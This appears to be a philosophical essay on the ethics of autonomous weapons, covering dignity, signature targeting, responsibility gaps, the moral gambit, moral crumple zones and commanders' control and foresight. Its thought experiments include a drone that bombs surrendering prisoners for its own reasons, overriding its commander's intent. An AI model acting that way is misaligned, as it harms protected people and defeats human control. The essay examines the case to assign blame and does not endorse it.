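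A human who can show mercy can also commit atrocities. Leveringhaus mentions Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. Bales and Orwell both departed from what soldiers are expected to do, and an army that leaves soldiers free to choose as Orwell did has to accept some risk that one will act as Bales did. Heller expects the harm from stress and anger in war to far outweigh the good that compassion does, and notes that compassion sometimes leads to bad outcomes. That may well be true, but it is hard to check, because investigators can count the dead after a massacre but usually have no record of a soldier holding fire.

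The comparison between a soldier alone and a machine alone also leaves out an arrangement in which the machine proposes only attacks it has screened for legality, and a human can refuse them but can't order others. The human can still hold fire, as Orwell did, but can't use the weapon as Bales used his. This resembles Asaro's idea of the machine as adviser, and seems to me the best answer to Heller where it is available. It requires a working communications link and enough time for the human to decide whether to refuse. Heller would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with one for "meaningful human certification", which puts more weight on what people do before the weapon is used.

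In *Crimes of dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz complain that scholars who defend autonomous weapons as more humane too often rely on an abstract and idealised account of their own. They argue that the weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they kill, because official authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. If they are right, a test that compares one machine with one soldier misses some of the harm. The same worry applies to Devitt's proposal, which relies on commanders to take their fiftieth directive as seriously as their first.

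### Killed for matching a description

The ICRC held a meeting on the ethics of autonomous weapons in August 2017, with Sparrow and Leveringhaus among the experts. The resulting report, the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), contrasts two ways of choosing a target. Someone with an ordinary weapon attacks a specific armoured vehicle, at the corner of that street, now. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon gives it a technical description, or "signature", which might fit many vehicles, and sets it loose within so many square kilometres for so many hours. The ICRC reports the argument that such a user does not apply their intent to each attack, and links it to a concern about dignity. Put together, the argument is:

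1. To respect the dignity of the people we kill, a human must have judged that there was reason to attack them in the specific circumstances.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon has judged only that it may attack whatever fits a signature.
3. So nobody has judged the case of the particular person who dies.
4. So the killing undermines that person's dignity, even if they were a lawful target.

On this view, an investigator could explain afterwards that the soldiers died because they matched the signature, but that wouldn't justify the attack. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, said that such weapons turn people into "zeros and ones", and Human Rights Watch similarly objects to algorithms that reduce people to data points.

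Leveringhaus rejects the dignity argument and distrusts appeals to dignity in general, noting that people use them both for and against assisted suicide. When a soldier fires a mortar at enemy positions and kills one man but not the man beside him, we may never know why the first man died, except that he was a combatant in the wrong place. An autonomous weapon that attacks one of three enemy soldiers selects its target just as arbitrarily, after its programmer has decided that all three may be attacked. Leveringhaus concludes that either both kinds of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or neither does.

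Sparrow's version of the argument depends on whether the robot or an officer does the killing. *Robots and respect* (2016) draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel for the idea that we owe even our enemies respect for their humanity. If the robot itself is the killer, it can't show that respect. But Sparrow concedes that the argument is much weaker if the robot is only the means by which an officer kills, because the officer can have an attitude to the people the weapon will attack, even without knowing who they are.

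Devitt's argument depends on this second picture, which I think is right. People can show respect for strangers they'll never meet. A commander who delays a mission for a month until the drone can recognise a white flag shows some respect for whoever may later wave one. This undermines the claim that a decision made in advance can't contain any respect, though it doesn't establish that the respect is sufficient.

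People seem to care about how they might be killed. The ICRC cites a 2015 survey of 1,000 people from 49 countries, in which 60 per cent said they would rather be attacked by remote-controlled weapons than by autonomous ones. Heller points out that somebody under a falling bomb can't tell whether the weapon is remote-controlled or autonomous. Some people might prefer to be killed by a machine, since a human killer could have shown them mercy but chose not to. The survey is better evidence of what people find repugnant than of what dignity requires.

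### Bombs, barrages and torpedoes

Armed forces have long used weapons that they cannot stop after release, although some missiles can be disarmed in flight. In the Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet, and a bomb dropped from that height takes about half a minute to reach the ground. A cruise missile can be in the air far longer, and a delayed fuse can postpone the explosion longer still.

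Leveringhaus answers that a bomber pilot still has to decide whether to push the button. But a commander also has to decide whether to release the drone, so the button can't be the difference. If the complaint is simply that nobody can reconsider, the difference is one of duration. In half a minute little is likely to happen that would change a pilot's mind, whereas in two days a great deal might. (The legal duty to call off an attack raises a related problem.)

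The pilot also has a particular target to reconsider before releasing the bomb, whereas the drone's commander has only a general description. Heller tries to show that ordinary weapons can be used just as generally, without a particular target in mind. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. The Brimstone missile can search for a tank with a particular radar signature. In barrage fire, gunners shell an area without aiming at anyone in particular, and in "reconnaissance by fire" soldiers shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone fires back. Heller concludes that autonomous and ordinary weapons do not differ qualitatively in the kinds of target they attack.

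The examples prove less than that when checked against the details the ICRC lists, which are the target, the place and the time. Gunners who fire a barrage don't know whom they will hit, but they choose the area and the moment. In Heller's example, a helicopter crew doesn't choose the exact submarine, but it drops the torpedo after a sonar contact, so somebody has judged that a submarine is probably there now. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region for a day leaves all three details open within wide limits. Heller's closest example is CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine that waited on the seabed and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range, but mines are a disputed precedent.

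So I think the difference is one of degree, because gradually widening a barrage's area and lengthening its duration could turn it into something like the drone's patrol. But differences of degree can still matter morally, and the ICRC thinks this one does. It contrasts a ten-minute flight with two days of loitering and asks for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what happens. It admits that it hasn't been settled how close the connection must be.

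Heller also relies on the claim that armies have used these older weapons without ethical objection. But one of the examples, the "signature strikes" in which American drones attacked groups of unidentified men who fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, drew fierce criticism. Leveringhaus draws the opposite lesson from similar comparisons, suggesting that if the argument from agency also counts against high-altitude bombing, such bombing may be more troubling than people have assumed.

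### If the machine never made a mistake

A drone that could identify lawful targets perfectly would recognise the surrender and spare the column, so much of the ordinary case against releasing it would disappear. Leveringhaus thinks the main problem with such weapons at present is their unpredictability, which makes it reckless to use them in most places. The three arguments do not depend on the weapons being unpredictable.

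Asaro holds that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a human in deciding to use force. This is hard to accept if the machine would save enough lives. Heller quotes three philosophers who imagine autonomous weapons reducing civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, and suggest that this might well outweigh their moral objection. Even Sparrow grants that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using them. Asaro can reply that the same machine could advise a soldier and save most of the same people. The principle would then lead to many more deaths only where there is no time or no radio link for the advice, but those are the situations in which Devitt wants a directive.

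Leveringhaus's objection would also apply to a perfectly accurate drone, which would still shoot Orwell's half-dressed soldier. But saving many more lives would outweigh it, and Shany and Shereshevsky likewise accept that machines that dramatically outperformed people could override their argument. The ICRC says that even a highly reliable weapon could raise concerns about agency and dignity when it attacks combatants. These concerns are most acute for weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to ban. In a later position paper, it recommends that states adopt new legally binding rules.

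These arguments don't rule out every decision made in advance. Suppose an officer studies a bunker and sets a missile to hit it in three hours. The officer has considered this particular target, and the ICRC distinguishes cruise missiles from autonomous weapons because cruise missiles are meant to hit a specific target at a specific time. Asaro could probably accept the strike too. Leveringhaus's argument counts somewhat against it if nobody can stop the missile, however specific the target. His argument has much less force against a drone with very general orders if a person is watching and has time to override it. To meet all these objections, a commander would have to choose the specific target and keep the power to call off the attack.

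A commander could also give a perfect drone a photograph of one enemy general and a week to find and kill him. If dignity requires only that somebody has judged the person who dies, this drone does better than one that hunts for tanks, whose crews nobody has thought about. Yet many people would find it at least as disturbing. I think this is because the judgement has to cover the circumstances of the attack as well as the identity of the target. The commander can forbid an attack if the general is lying wounded in a hospital or surrendering, and a perfect drone would comply. But the drone may also find him in a situation that nobody considered, and the earlier decision that he was a proper target does not settle whether to kill him then.

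## The case that no one is responsible, and the proposal to accept responsibility beforehand

The most troubling position in this debate is that nobody is to blame for the bombing of the soldiers in the column, even though a person who had bombed them deliberately would have committed a war crime.

Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, which mostly discusses lifts, medical software and a robot dog rather than weapons. Matthias starts from the ordinary case, in which people who use a machine as its manufacturer specified accept responsibility for what it does, because the manual tells them what to expect and so gives them control. If a candle burns the house down in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a Mars rover drops into a hole during a sandstorm. The technician steering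 it from Earth has to wait twenty minutes for a signal to arrive, so we don't blame the technician, and society bears the cost.

Now suppose the rover steers itself and learns from the ground it has crossed. It misjudges a new stretch and falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer's method was sound, since the error came from what the rover had learned on Mars. Matthias expects such cases to become more common. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use must make some errors, and its designers cannot remove them all without stopping it from learning.

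Matthias argues that statistics don't settle who is responsible. A manufacturer may know that 97 per cent of its lifts run close to their best performance, but he says this doesn't rule out errors. He seems to dismiss statistics too quickly, because someone who knows a failure rate and goes ahead anyway has chosen to take a risk, and we can ask whether that choice was reasonable. Matthias thinks modern societies need learning machines and doesn't want to give them up, so he concludes that morality and law must find some way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

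### Why somebody has to answer

Sparrow draws a stronger conclusion, that it would be wrong to use such machines in war at all. The argument rests on the principle that a just war requires us to be able to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what reasons that person had. The principle also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the culprits, and armies would then have less reason to restrain themselves. Sparrow accepts that war produces accidents for which no one is responsible, but objects to a kind of weapon that typically leaves no one responsible.

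Sparrow considers three candidates. The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then whoever uses it is responsible. If the weapon learns from experience, its choices may also depend as much on that experience as on its original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

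The commander is the obvious alternative, and armies already treat artillery this way. The officer who orders gunners to fire accepts the risk that some shells will land wide. Sparrow says the comparison might be close enough if autonomous weapons were merely erratic. But people expect these weapons to be more accurate than shells, so Sparrow takes their autonomy to be the ability to choose their own targets, which means that orders influence what they do without determining it. Once a weapon can do that, he argues, it is no longer fair to hold the commander responsible for the people it kills.

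The last candidate is the machine itself. To hold it responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to pity. Damaging a drone's circuits would not count. If engineers did build a machine that could suffer like this, it would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person in danger.

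Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to be held responsible for what they do. An army could decide that the commander will take the punishment, but that would be unfair to the commander, while punishing no one would be unfair to the dead. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects combat to become too fast for human approval. Even a pilot who fires at an aircraft because software has marked it as hostile is relying on the software's judgement.

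### What the commander could predict

Sparrow's argument that the commander is not responsible depends on what the commander could predict at tm, as a variation on the surrender case shows. As in Sparrow's original version, the drone has its own reasons for bombing the column, but here trials have shown that it bombs prisoners whenever guarding them would tie up too many troops. A commander who knows this and sends the drone to a front where the enemy is surrendering is plainly responsible, even though the drone chose the target, because the commander could predict that choice.

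In the other variation, a gust of wind, rather than any choice by the drone, carries a bomb meant for a tank onto the column. Nobody could have predicted that gust, but the commander knew that bombs drift, and Sparrow holds an officer in this position responsible for the decision to fire. So ordinary uncertainty doesn't clear the commander either. The commander is cleared only if the machine acts in a way that the commander could not have anticipated at tm, even as a risk.

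This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Sparrow's argument, in which the possibility of attacking the wrong target is inherent in autonomy. If so, any well-informed commander knows about that possibility, but may not know how likely it is or what would set it off. Sparrow could reply that the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not for the massacre. Himmelreich replies that control over the risk is enough.

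The version of the case also matters. Sparrow says existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and he would probably say the same of a drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. This drone has no will of its own to blame, so anyone who sees a responsibility gap here has to argue, as Matthias does, from the limits on people's ability to predict and control the machine.

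### When the risk is tolerable

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller think Sparrow has misread the example of child soldiers. They agree that immature agents can create a responsibility gap. When two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a toddler in Britain in 1993, perhaps nobody was fully responsible, if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army kidnapped and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is at least negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it, or to give a machine a task it isn't competent to perform.

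Even a competent machine will sometimes fail, and Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable something must be given its cost and the consequences of failure. Someone has to decide this level for a bridge, because no bridge is built to survive everything. If the bridge collapses under conditions it should have withstood, the engineer or the inspector is probably to blame. If it collapses because someone drove an overweight lorry across it, the driver is. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps no one is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

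Public authorities would set the reliability required of an autonomous weapon, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only under the specified conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if everyone did their part and the required reliability was less than perfect, the weapon might still kill, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants it attacked, and nobody would be to blame.

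Simpson and Müller respond to the objection that morality requires perfection here, since the civilians never agreed to the risk and an army that replaces its soldiers with machines seems to shift danger from its own side onto them. They compare ways to reduce a risk, starting from an example by the philosopher James Lenman in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

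| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but some more than others | none for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

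The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, and they could reasonably object. The fourth policy is unequal too, but everyone is safer than they were. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the fourth policy, with the attacking side's soldiers facing no risk and the other side's civilians facing less than they would from human troops. Giving everyone a risk of 1 in 2 million would be fairer and would also lead to ten expected deaths, but they say these weapons do not offer that option.

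They therefore require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows. If the drone in the surrender case recognises 95 surrenders in 100, we should ask how many of them human soldiers would have recognised, and whether engineers could have made the drone more accurate. These questions are hard, but testers can start on them, unlike the question of whether a drone really chooses.

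The comparison with human troops assumes that the war would have happened anyway. A government that can fight without losing soldiers may start wars it would otherwise have avoided, and in those wars the enemy's civilians would have been safer without the machines. Simpson and Müller acknowledge this problem and present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They also concede to Sparrow that some deaths that look wrongful would leave no one to blame, but they don't think this makes the weapon impermissible.

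Even then, someone may have to answer for the harm. Simpson and Müller discuss a company that sells the malaria drug mefloquine, knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate. If the drug is valuable enough overall, the company does nothing wrong by selling it, but it may still owe those patients compensation.

### The soldier's share

The title of Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* refers to the responsibility for a killing that belongs to the soldier who carries it out, as opposed to the leaders who started the war. When a machine does the killing, this share seems to belong to nobody. Schieman replies that soldiers have never borne it alone, so others can still be blamed.

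The main example is Steven Green, an American private whose unit deployed to Iraq in 2005. Green and other soldiers left their post, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived Green's criminal record to let him enlist. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds that Green's guilt does not lessen that of his superiors, who would have been negligent in keeping him on duty even if he had never killed anyone.

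Like Green, an autonomous weapon may be unable to tell whom it is allowed to kill, though it has no malice. A commander therefore has to know what it can't do and confine it to places where those limits don't matter much. The US Navy claimed that its CAPTOR mine could distinguish Soviet submarines from other traffic. Since every such system makes errors, Schieman says, the navy was responsible for choosing where and when to lay it. Crews of ships with the Aegis defence system generally save its fully automatic mode for a last resort, when an incoming missile looks very different from a passing airliner.

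This is sound advice, and it explains why a careless commander is to blame. But Green's superiors had plenty of warning. The harder case is a commander who investigated everything and was still surprised. Schieman answers the complaint that blaming this commander would be unfair with "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden and commanders are uniquely able to ensure that their forces kill lawfully. That is a good reason to give commanders demanding duties, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's question of whether we could hold the commander responsible *justly*.

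Schieman also grants that Sparrow is right to be troubled. New weapons will demand more foresight and competence from the people who use them, and many people may share the blame for what machines do. The most difficult cases will be machines that seem to understand more than they do. Schieman suggests treating them somewhat as the law treats teenagers, by allowing them to do less than they appear capable of.

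### The moral gambit

If it is unfair to impose blame on a careful commander, perhaps the commander can accept it voluntarily. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed this in 2022 and called it a "moral gambit". According to Chomanski's summary in *A Moral Bind?* (2023), their rule is that a military may use an autonomous weapon only if a person has knowingly and willingly accepted responsibility beforehand for any acts of the weapon that nobody could have predicted or intended.

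In this respect, commanders who take the gambit are like gamblers. Gamblers choose to play without knowing how the dice will fall, and they can't recover their stake by pointing out that they didn't expect to lose. Similarly, the commanders know that the weapon may do something terrible that nobody intended. They hope it won't, and they give up in advance the excuse that they couldn't have known.

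Taddeo and Blanchard say that nobody can order an officer to take the gambit, and that it doesn't come with a rank. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed that people in high office take on this responsibility as part of the job. Taddeo and Blanchard object that this would assign responsibility by position, regardless of what the person had decided or done. Under their own proposal, the person must have a real choice about whether to use the weapon. Fairness also requires that the person know what they are accepting, so the weapon's workings must be interpretable, its makers and users must assess how predictable it is, and the person deciding must understand both the technology and the place where it will operate. The military must audit the system and have a process for remedying mistakes.

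Accepting responsibility beforehand would be difficult to keep voluntary in an army, because a captain who declines may lose the next promotion to one who agrees.

Taddeo and Blanchard also restrict the gambit to non-lethal weapons, meaning those whose purpose is not to kill or permanently injure people. With a lethal weapon, the officer would be betting other people's lives, which no one has the right to do, however willing they are. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be attacked, but on this view they did so on the understanding that an opponent would take their lives intentionally, not through a lost bet. The commander in the surrender case therefore can't take the gambit. A commander who sends a drone to destroy unoccupied radar stations could take it, if every effort had been made to avoid deaths. But that drone might still kill a technician who had gone back inside,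 so this commander is also betting other people's lives, though with a lower chance that someone dies. If the objection is to making such a bet at all, it is hard to see why the weapon's purpose should matter.

### What armies do with blame

Chomanski accepts the restriction for the sake of argument and asks what would happen to someone whose gambit failed. Suppose Jay, a senior military official, follows all the rules and takes the gambit, and the weapon does serious damage. Chomanski thinks that if Jay is responsible, Jay should normally face some adverse consequence, though not necessarily a legal one.

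The record suggests that Jay wouldn't. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake, and in December it announced it would punish nobody. Chomanski cites a 2014 Amnesty International report that found that American military justice relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts and that commanders decide whether a case goes to trial. Outsiders exert little pressure, since most voters know little about foreign policy, and in 2010 only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full time.

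If the military did enforce the gambit, Chomanski sees the opposite danger, that officers who expect blame for a bad deployment, and none for failing to deploy, may leave a weapon unused when it could have saved lives. Something similar happened at the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1980s, when a team was ready to recommend approval of a new kind of insulin after four months. The average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

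These are real problems, but neither is specific to the gambit. People carried out the Kabul strike, so if lenient institutions prevent anyone from being responsible for harm by autonomous weapons, they do the same for ordinary ones. Chomanski also allows that Jay might feel responsible without being punished, and that outsiders could blame Jay and use the case to expose the institution's failure. With a signed acceptance, they would know whom to ask. How much excessive caution matters depends on the weapon. Hesitation over a missile defence could get a ship's crew killed, whereas a commander who decides against an attack drone may have other ways to fight. Chomanski doesn't recommend abandoning the gambit, but calls for more research into which kind of error militaries should try hardest to avoid.

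### Whether anyone can agree to be blamed

A deeper problem would remain even in an army with perfect courts. Two commanders might release identical drones with the same care and on the same evidence, when only one of them has signed an acceptance of responsibility. Both drones then do the same harm in a way nobody could have foreseen. If acceptance creates blame, the commander who signed is more to blame. That can't be right, because the two differ only in their willingness to answer for the consequences.

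Suppose a retired colonel with no role in the mission offers to take the blame for whatever the drone does. Relatives of the dead who resented the colonel would be resenting the wrong person. Taddeo and Blanchard would rule this out, because they require the person to have played a key part in designing, developing or using the weapon. But then responsibility depends on that part, not on the offer. Signing a document to accept responsibility doesn't change whether a commander is to blame. The commander is to blame if the risk was unreasonable, and has done nothing wrong if the risk was reasonable and the commander took every care.

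The comparison with a bet supports this. People who lose a bet owe money only because they agreed to pay, and losing doesn't show that they did anything wrong. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's loan must repay it if the friend can't, but that doesn't make the guarantor a reckless borrower. Although an agreement can create a debt, it can't make someone deserve blame for something they did blamelessly.

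The responsibility a commander can accept beforehand is therefore a set of duties. These might include explaining the mission to the families, seeing that they receive compensation, and grounding the other drones until engineers have found the fault. The mefloquine example shows that someone can owe compensation without being at fault. A commander who accepts these duties and then deletes the drone's records is to blame for deleting them, so accepting duties can lead to blame indirectly.

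Taddeo and Blanchard want the person to go further and accept praise or blame as a judgement of their own character. There is something attractive about a commander who says "this was my doing" after a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, and we would think badly of one who shrugged. But we would blame the second commander for being indifferent to the bombing, not for the bombing itself.

Accepting these duties meets part of Sparrow's demand. Sparrow says someone should accept responsibility for the decision to take a life, or be someone we can hold responsible for it, and relatives should learn who this person is and what their reasons were. The commander can come forward and explain why the drone was there, but can't give a reason for killing these particular soldiers, because nobody had one. Like signing a directive, accepting responsibility doesn't make the attack permissible.

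### Blame for the nearest person

When a complicated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls, and seldom conclude that nobody is to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, a human operator who had only limited control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology.

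In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. The Airbus's controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found a combination of causes, and Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

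Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but the aircraft's design had made those mistakes more likely, and years of relying on automation had left the pilots little practice at flying by hand. In 1979 the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant likewise worsened an accident partly because their control room had no direct gauge of a critical water level, and early headlines blamed human error. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's self-driving mode had also disabled the car's built-in safety features, which might have stopped it in time.

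Blame doesn't always fall on the human operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. Those accidents came to light slowly, and by the time they were widely known, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. A drone strike on surrendering soldiers would be such an accident.

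A commander who sincerely accepts responsibility beforehand knows the risks, has time to think about them, and can refuse to send the drone, unlike the Air France pilots, who had minutes to deal with an emergency and were blamed by others after they died. But an army could use the same signed document to create a crumple zone. Suppose the manufacturer concealed how badly the drone performs in fog, and a general cut its trials short to meet a deadline. Both would benefit from a captain's signature accepting responsibility for anything unforeseen. Taddeo and Blanchard would not count an acceptance based on such bad information, but investigators would discover the problem only if they kept asking questions after finding the signature.

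## The case that the commander is responsible for what follows

Commanders need to accept responsibility beforehand, as in the moral gambit, only if they would not otherwise be responsible. Himmelreich argues that they usually would be. Sparrow and Matthias both rely on the claim that nobody has enough control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Himmelreich rejects that claim but grants, for the sake of argument, that a responsibility gap would be a serious problem and that responsibility requires control.

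Himmelreich also defines such a gap as a case where a machine does something nobody is responsible for, but a person who did the same thing would be responsible. The machine must make decisions in at least a minimal sense, which rules out floods and landslides but, as Himmelreich admits, not animals. A bear that kills a hiker meets all the conditions, yet few people think bears raise a special ethical problem. Armed drones seem different because someone sends them, which is also a reason to doubt that nobody is responsible.

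### Control over an outcome

On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order the commander can give
2. if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur
3. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur

The second and third conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, not only as things actually turned out. Himmelreich calls this robust tracking control, because the outcome reliably tracks the order. An officer who orders a shot into the dark and happens to hit a sentry did not have it, since the same order would usually have missed. Making an outcome more likely is not enough either. (Himmelreich leaves open which situations count as relevantly similar, and a good deal depends on this.)

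A commander can have this control from a distance. Suppose the order is for a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound at six in the morning. The compound is destroyed if the commander gives the order and stays standing if not, so the commander controls what happens to it, even if asleep at six.

The patrol is a harder case. The drone goes out with orders to attack legitimate targets, loses contact and destroys an enemy truck. If the truck had set out ten minutes later, the drone might have attacked a different one or found nothing. The order did not determine what would happen to this truck, so by Himmelreich's definition the commander did not control it. The problem about control therefore arises even when the patrol goes as planned.

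Himmelreich responds by separating the particular outcome, the destruction of this truck, from a "probabilistic outcome", in which the drone goes out and destroys some target or none. The commander controls the second because it includes the drone's deployment, as Himmelreich explains in a note. Without the deployment, the outcome would be certain whatever the commander did, since either some target is destroyed or none is. So the commander controls whether to expose the people in the region to the drone, which is much less than choosing who dies. But it matters to the soldiers in the column, who were in danger from this drone only because the commander sent it.

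The definition has a problem when someone else would have done the same thing. If a neighbouring unit's drone would have bombed the column anyway, the soldiers die whether or not this commander gives the order, so the third condition is not met. Himmelreich avoids this problem by assuming that commanders' areas of authority don't overlap.

### The risk and the deaths

Someone might object that the commander is responsible for the bombing of these soldiers, not for an abstract risk. Himmelreich replies that the following three claims cannot all be true:

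1. The commander did not control whether the drone bombed these soldiers.
2. Nobody is responsible for something they did not control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of these soldiers.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a weaker notion of control, called guidance control, which depends on how a person came to act, not on whether they could have brought about something else. People have guidance control when they act from a way of deciding that is their own and can recognise and respond to reasons. A commander who weighs the evidence and releases the drone arguably has guidance control even over the particular bombing, which would make the first claim false. People who believe in moral luck reject the second claim. They hold a careless driver who hits a child responsible for more than an equally careless driver who gets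 home safely, though only chance separates the two.

Himmelreich rejects the third claim and says that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. He uses a comparison to show that this does not let the commander off. A killer has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer switches it on, and the first captive dies. The killer had no control over which captive died, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. We can still say that the killer is responsible for the first captive's death, as long as we understand that this responsibility rests on the killer's control over whether either captive died.

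But the killer was certain to kill somebody and meant to, whereas the commander hoped to hit only lawful targets. Himmelreich next considers a mountain-rescue commander who sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander must explain why the attempt was worth the risk, and may owe an apology, but is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

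The argument shows that a careful commander is answerable, but it leaves open when the commander is also to blame. Sparrow wanted more than this. The soldiers' relatives would learn why the commander ran the risk, but they might well feel that bombing surrendering soldiers calls for more than an explanation. Himmelreich could reply that when a person carries out such a bombing, it is a crime because that person chose it or was at fault, and that without choice or fault there is no crime and so no need for a culprit. This reply works fairly well for a drone that makes a mistake. It works less well for Sparrow's original drone, which kills prisoners for its own reasons, though Himmelreich treats that too as a risk the commander chose to run.

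The same reasoning applies to people who command people. A US Army regulation makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". A colonel decides whether a platoon goes out and with what orders, though not each shot it fires. Himmelreich wants to support the general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

Himmelreich limits the argument to cases in which the commander could have avoided the risk of harm by not deploying the weapon, but war doesn't always offer that choice. Filler argues that a commander who refuses to use AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm may have dirty hands too. If the alternative to the drone is an infantry patrol that would also sometimes shoot surrendering soldiers, the commander is choosing between two risks. The commander must still answer for that choice, but we should judge it by whether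 the drone was the worse risk.

### Tracing harm to an earlier choice

To be responsible, the commander must also have been able to foresee the harm. Philosophers have argued about how much foresight is enough, mostly using cases of drunkenness and bad character.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, return to the drunk driver, whom they call Dan. We can trace responsibility for the accident back to his drinking because he controlled how much he drank and everybody knows what alcohol does to driving. Tracing requires both control and foreseeability. We would excuse Dan if somebody had slipped a drug into his tea, because he would not have controlled the cause of the accident, or if he had taken a new medicine with an unknown side effect, because he could not have foreseen the result.

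Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that in many cases that seem to call for tracing, the person lacked the foresight it requires. In one case, Jeff decides at fifteen to become a jerk because he thinks girls like jerks. He succeeds, and in middle age, when he has to lay off some long-serving employees, he does it cruelly because he has become too insensitive to do it any other way. Jeff seems to be to blame, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, rethink how much people need to know to be responsible, or accept that they are responsible less often than we suppose. This threatens the case against the commander, who could not have foreseen this column at tm, when its soldiers may not yet have decided to surrender.

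Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff did not need to foresee the layoffs, only that he would treat some people badly. A drinker likewise doesn't need to know which pedestrian will be on the road. We can describe any outcome in more or less detail, including the commander's:

| Detail | What Jeff might foresee at fifteen | What the commander might foresee at tm |
|---|---|---|
| High | He will fire these employees, on this day, in this manner | The drone will bomb this column on this road |
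| Medium | He will fire some employees cruelly at some company | The drone will bomb some soldiers who are surrendering |
| Low | He will treat some people badly | The drone will attack someone it shouldn't |

Fischer and Tognazzini think the lowest level of detail is enough in Jeff's case. Himmelreich similarly says that anyone can foresee that a weapon might make mistakes.

That standard may be too weak. If knowing that something may go wrong counts as foresight, then everyone foresees every harm and ignorance never excuses anyone. A better standard would require people to be able to foresee the harm in enough detail to take a specific precaution against it. A commander who knows only that the drone may attack someone it shouldn't can do little except not use it, but one who knows that it misreads surrender can keep it away from units that are about to give up. The medium description meets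 this standard, and a commander who asks how the drone recognises surrender can foresee the harm in that much detail.

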